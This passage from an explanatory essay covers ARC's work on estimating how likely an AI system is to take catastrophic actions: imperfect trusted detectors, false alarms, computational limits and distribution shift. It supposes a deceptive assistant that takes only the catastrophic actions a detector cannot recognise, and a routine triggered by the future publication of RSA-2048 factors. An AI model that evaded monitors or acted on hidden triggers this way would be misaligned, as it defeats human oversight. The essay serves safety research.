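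Of all this work, Jones and colleagues' study comes closest to the way people use AI systems. But it assumes that test and deployment questions come from the same distribution, and that the worst cases in deployment follow the same pattern as the ten worst in the test. By analogy, if melting snow caused the ten highest floods on record, a line fitted to them may predict a larger snowmelt flood quite well, but it contains no information about a dam failure upstream.

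### Imperfect detectors

Each of these estimates includes only what the detector recognises as catastrophic. ARC's default plan is to use a weaker, trusted AI system as the detector. It would have more time than the system it checks, could question that system and run experiments, and would treat anything it didn't understand as potentially catastrophic.

Such a detector doesn't need to catch every catastrophic action. If the deceptive assistant acts on its intentions once in a trillion tests and the detector detects one case in 1,000, the estimate falls to 10<sup>−15</sup>, still far above 10<sup>−40</sup>. The plan fails if the detector can never recognise some catastrophic actions and the deceptive assistant can identify them. The assistant would then choose only those actions, and its estimated probability of catastrophe would be no higher than the harmless assistant's.

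False alarms cause the opposite problem. If an odd but harmless design triggers the detector once in a billion cases, the estimates for both assistants will be about one in a billion, and the deceptive one's extra one-in-a-trillion chance will be too small to notice. ARC hopes to improve detectors by looking at why an action seems harmless, since an action that is harmless should have a different explanation from one that a system chose because it looks harmless. It has not made this a priority, because it thinks the estimation methods are more likely to fail than the search for a useful detector.

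### The limits of computation

Estimating such probabilities accurately is at least NP-hard in general, so probably no efficient method works for every network. ARC illustrates this with logical formulas made up of many clauses, each of which is true if at least one of three conditions holds. If the conditions are independent coin flips, each clause is true with probability 7/8. A formula is true only if all its clauses are, so treating the clauses as independent gives a 100-clause formula a probability of (7/8)<sup>100</sup>, or about one in 600,000. But if the clauses contradict one another, the true probability is zero, and checking for this may be infeasible for large formulas.

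ARC replies that (7/8)<sup>100</sup> is still the right average over formulas with randomly chosen clauses, and that a good average is all one can reasonably ask for if someone really picked the formula at random. Training, however, selects networks for their performance, so an estimate based on random networks would ignore the most important fact about them. But all the information behind this selection was available to the training process, which is itself an efficient procedure. ARC therefore hopes to start with an estimate for a random network and update it at each training step, so that the estimate always reflects whatever shaped the network.

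If a system deliberately causes harm in some situations, the information used for the estimate should then include the reason. The work on random networks could be the starting point for this plan. ARC presents the rest as a hope, and the 2026 results on trained models don't test it, because they rely on sampling from finished networks.

### Whose distribution of inputs?

Even an exact calculation would give the probability of catastrophe only for inputs drawn from D, and distribution shift can make that probability a poor guide to deployment. Testers can broaden D by adding noise to the training data or by having other AI systems invent realistic cases. They can even give every possible input the same probability. That distribution includes any catastrophic input, but may give it hardly any weight. For example, a randomly chosen 309-digit number has a chance of less than 1 in 10<sup>300</sup>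 of being one of the factors of RSA-2048, but if somebody publishes the factors, a routine triggered by them may receive them the next day.

ARC accepts that broader distributions will not expose every deceptive system. A system might have information about a future opportunity that its testers don't know about or can't reproduce. ARC therefore argues that the estimate must use all the information the system has about its future inputs. If the routine predicts that somebody will publish the factors, D should give that event the same probability as the routine does. This requires extracting the information from the system's network, which is itself an unsolved problem.

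The distributions in the experiments were far simpler than the one Emmy's floodgate routine would need. In the comparisons of rare tokens, the researchers knew D exactly because they had built it from independent tokens, and the catastrophe was a single word. Dorman and colleagues estimated the probabilities of whole passages, but most of their results are for one fixed opening sentence. For random networks, D was a bell curve. A distribution for the floodgate routine would have to cover the river, the weather, the condition of the gauges and every message anyone might send, as well as how all of these respond to what the routine does.

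Emmy is smaller than her world, so any D she can store leaves something out. If D leaves out ice, even the most accurate method available will calculate the routine's chance of flooding the town as if the gate never froze.
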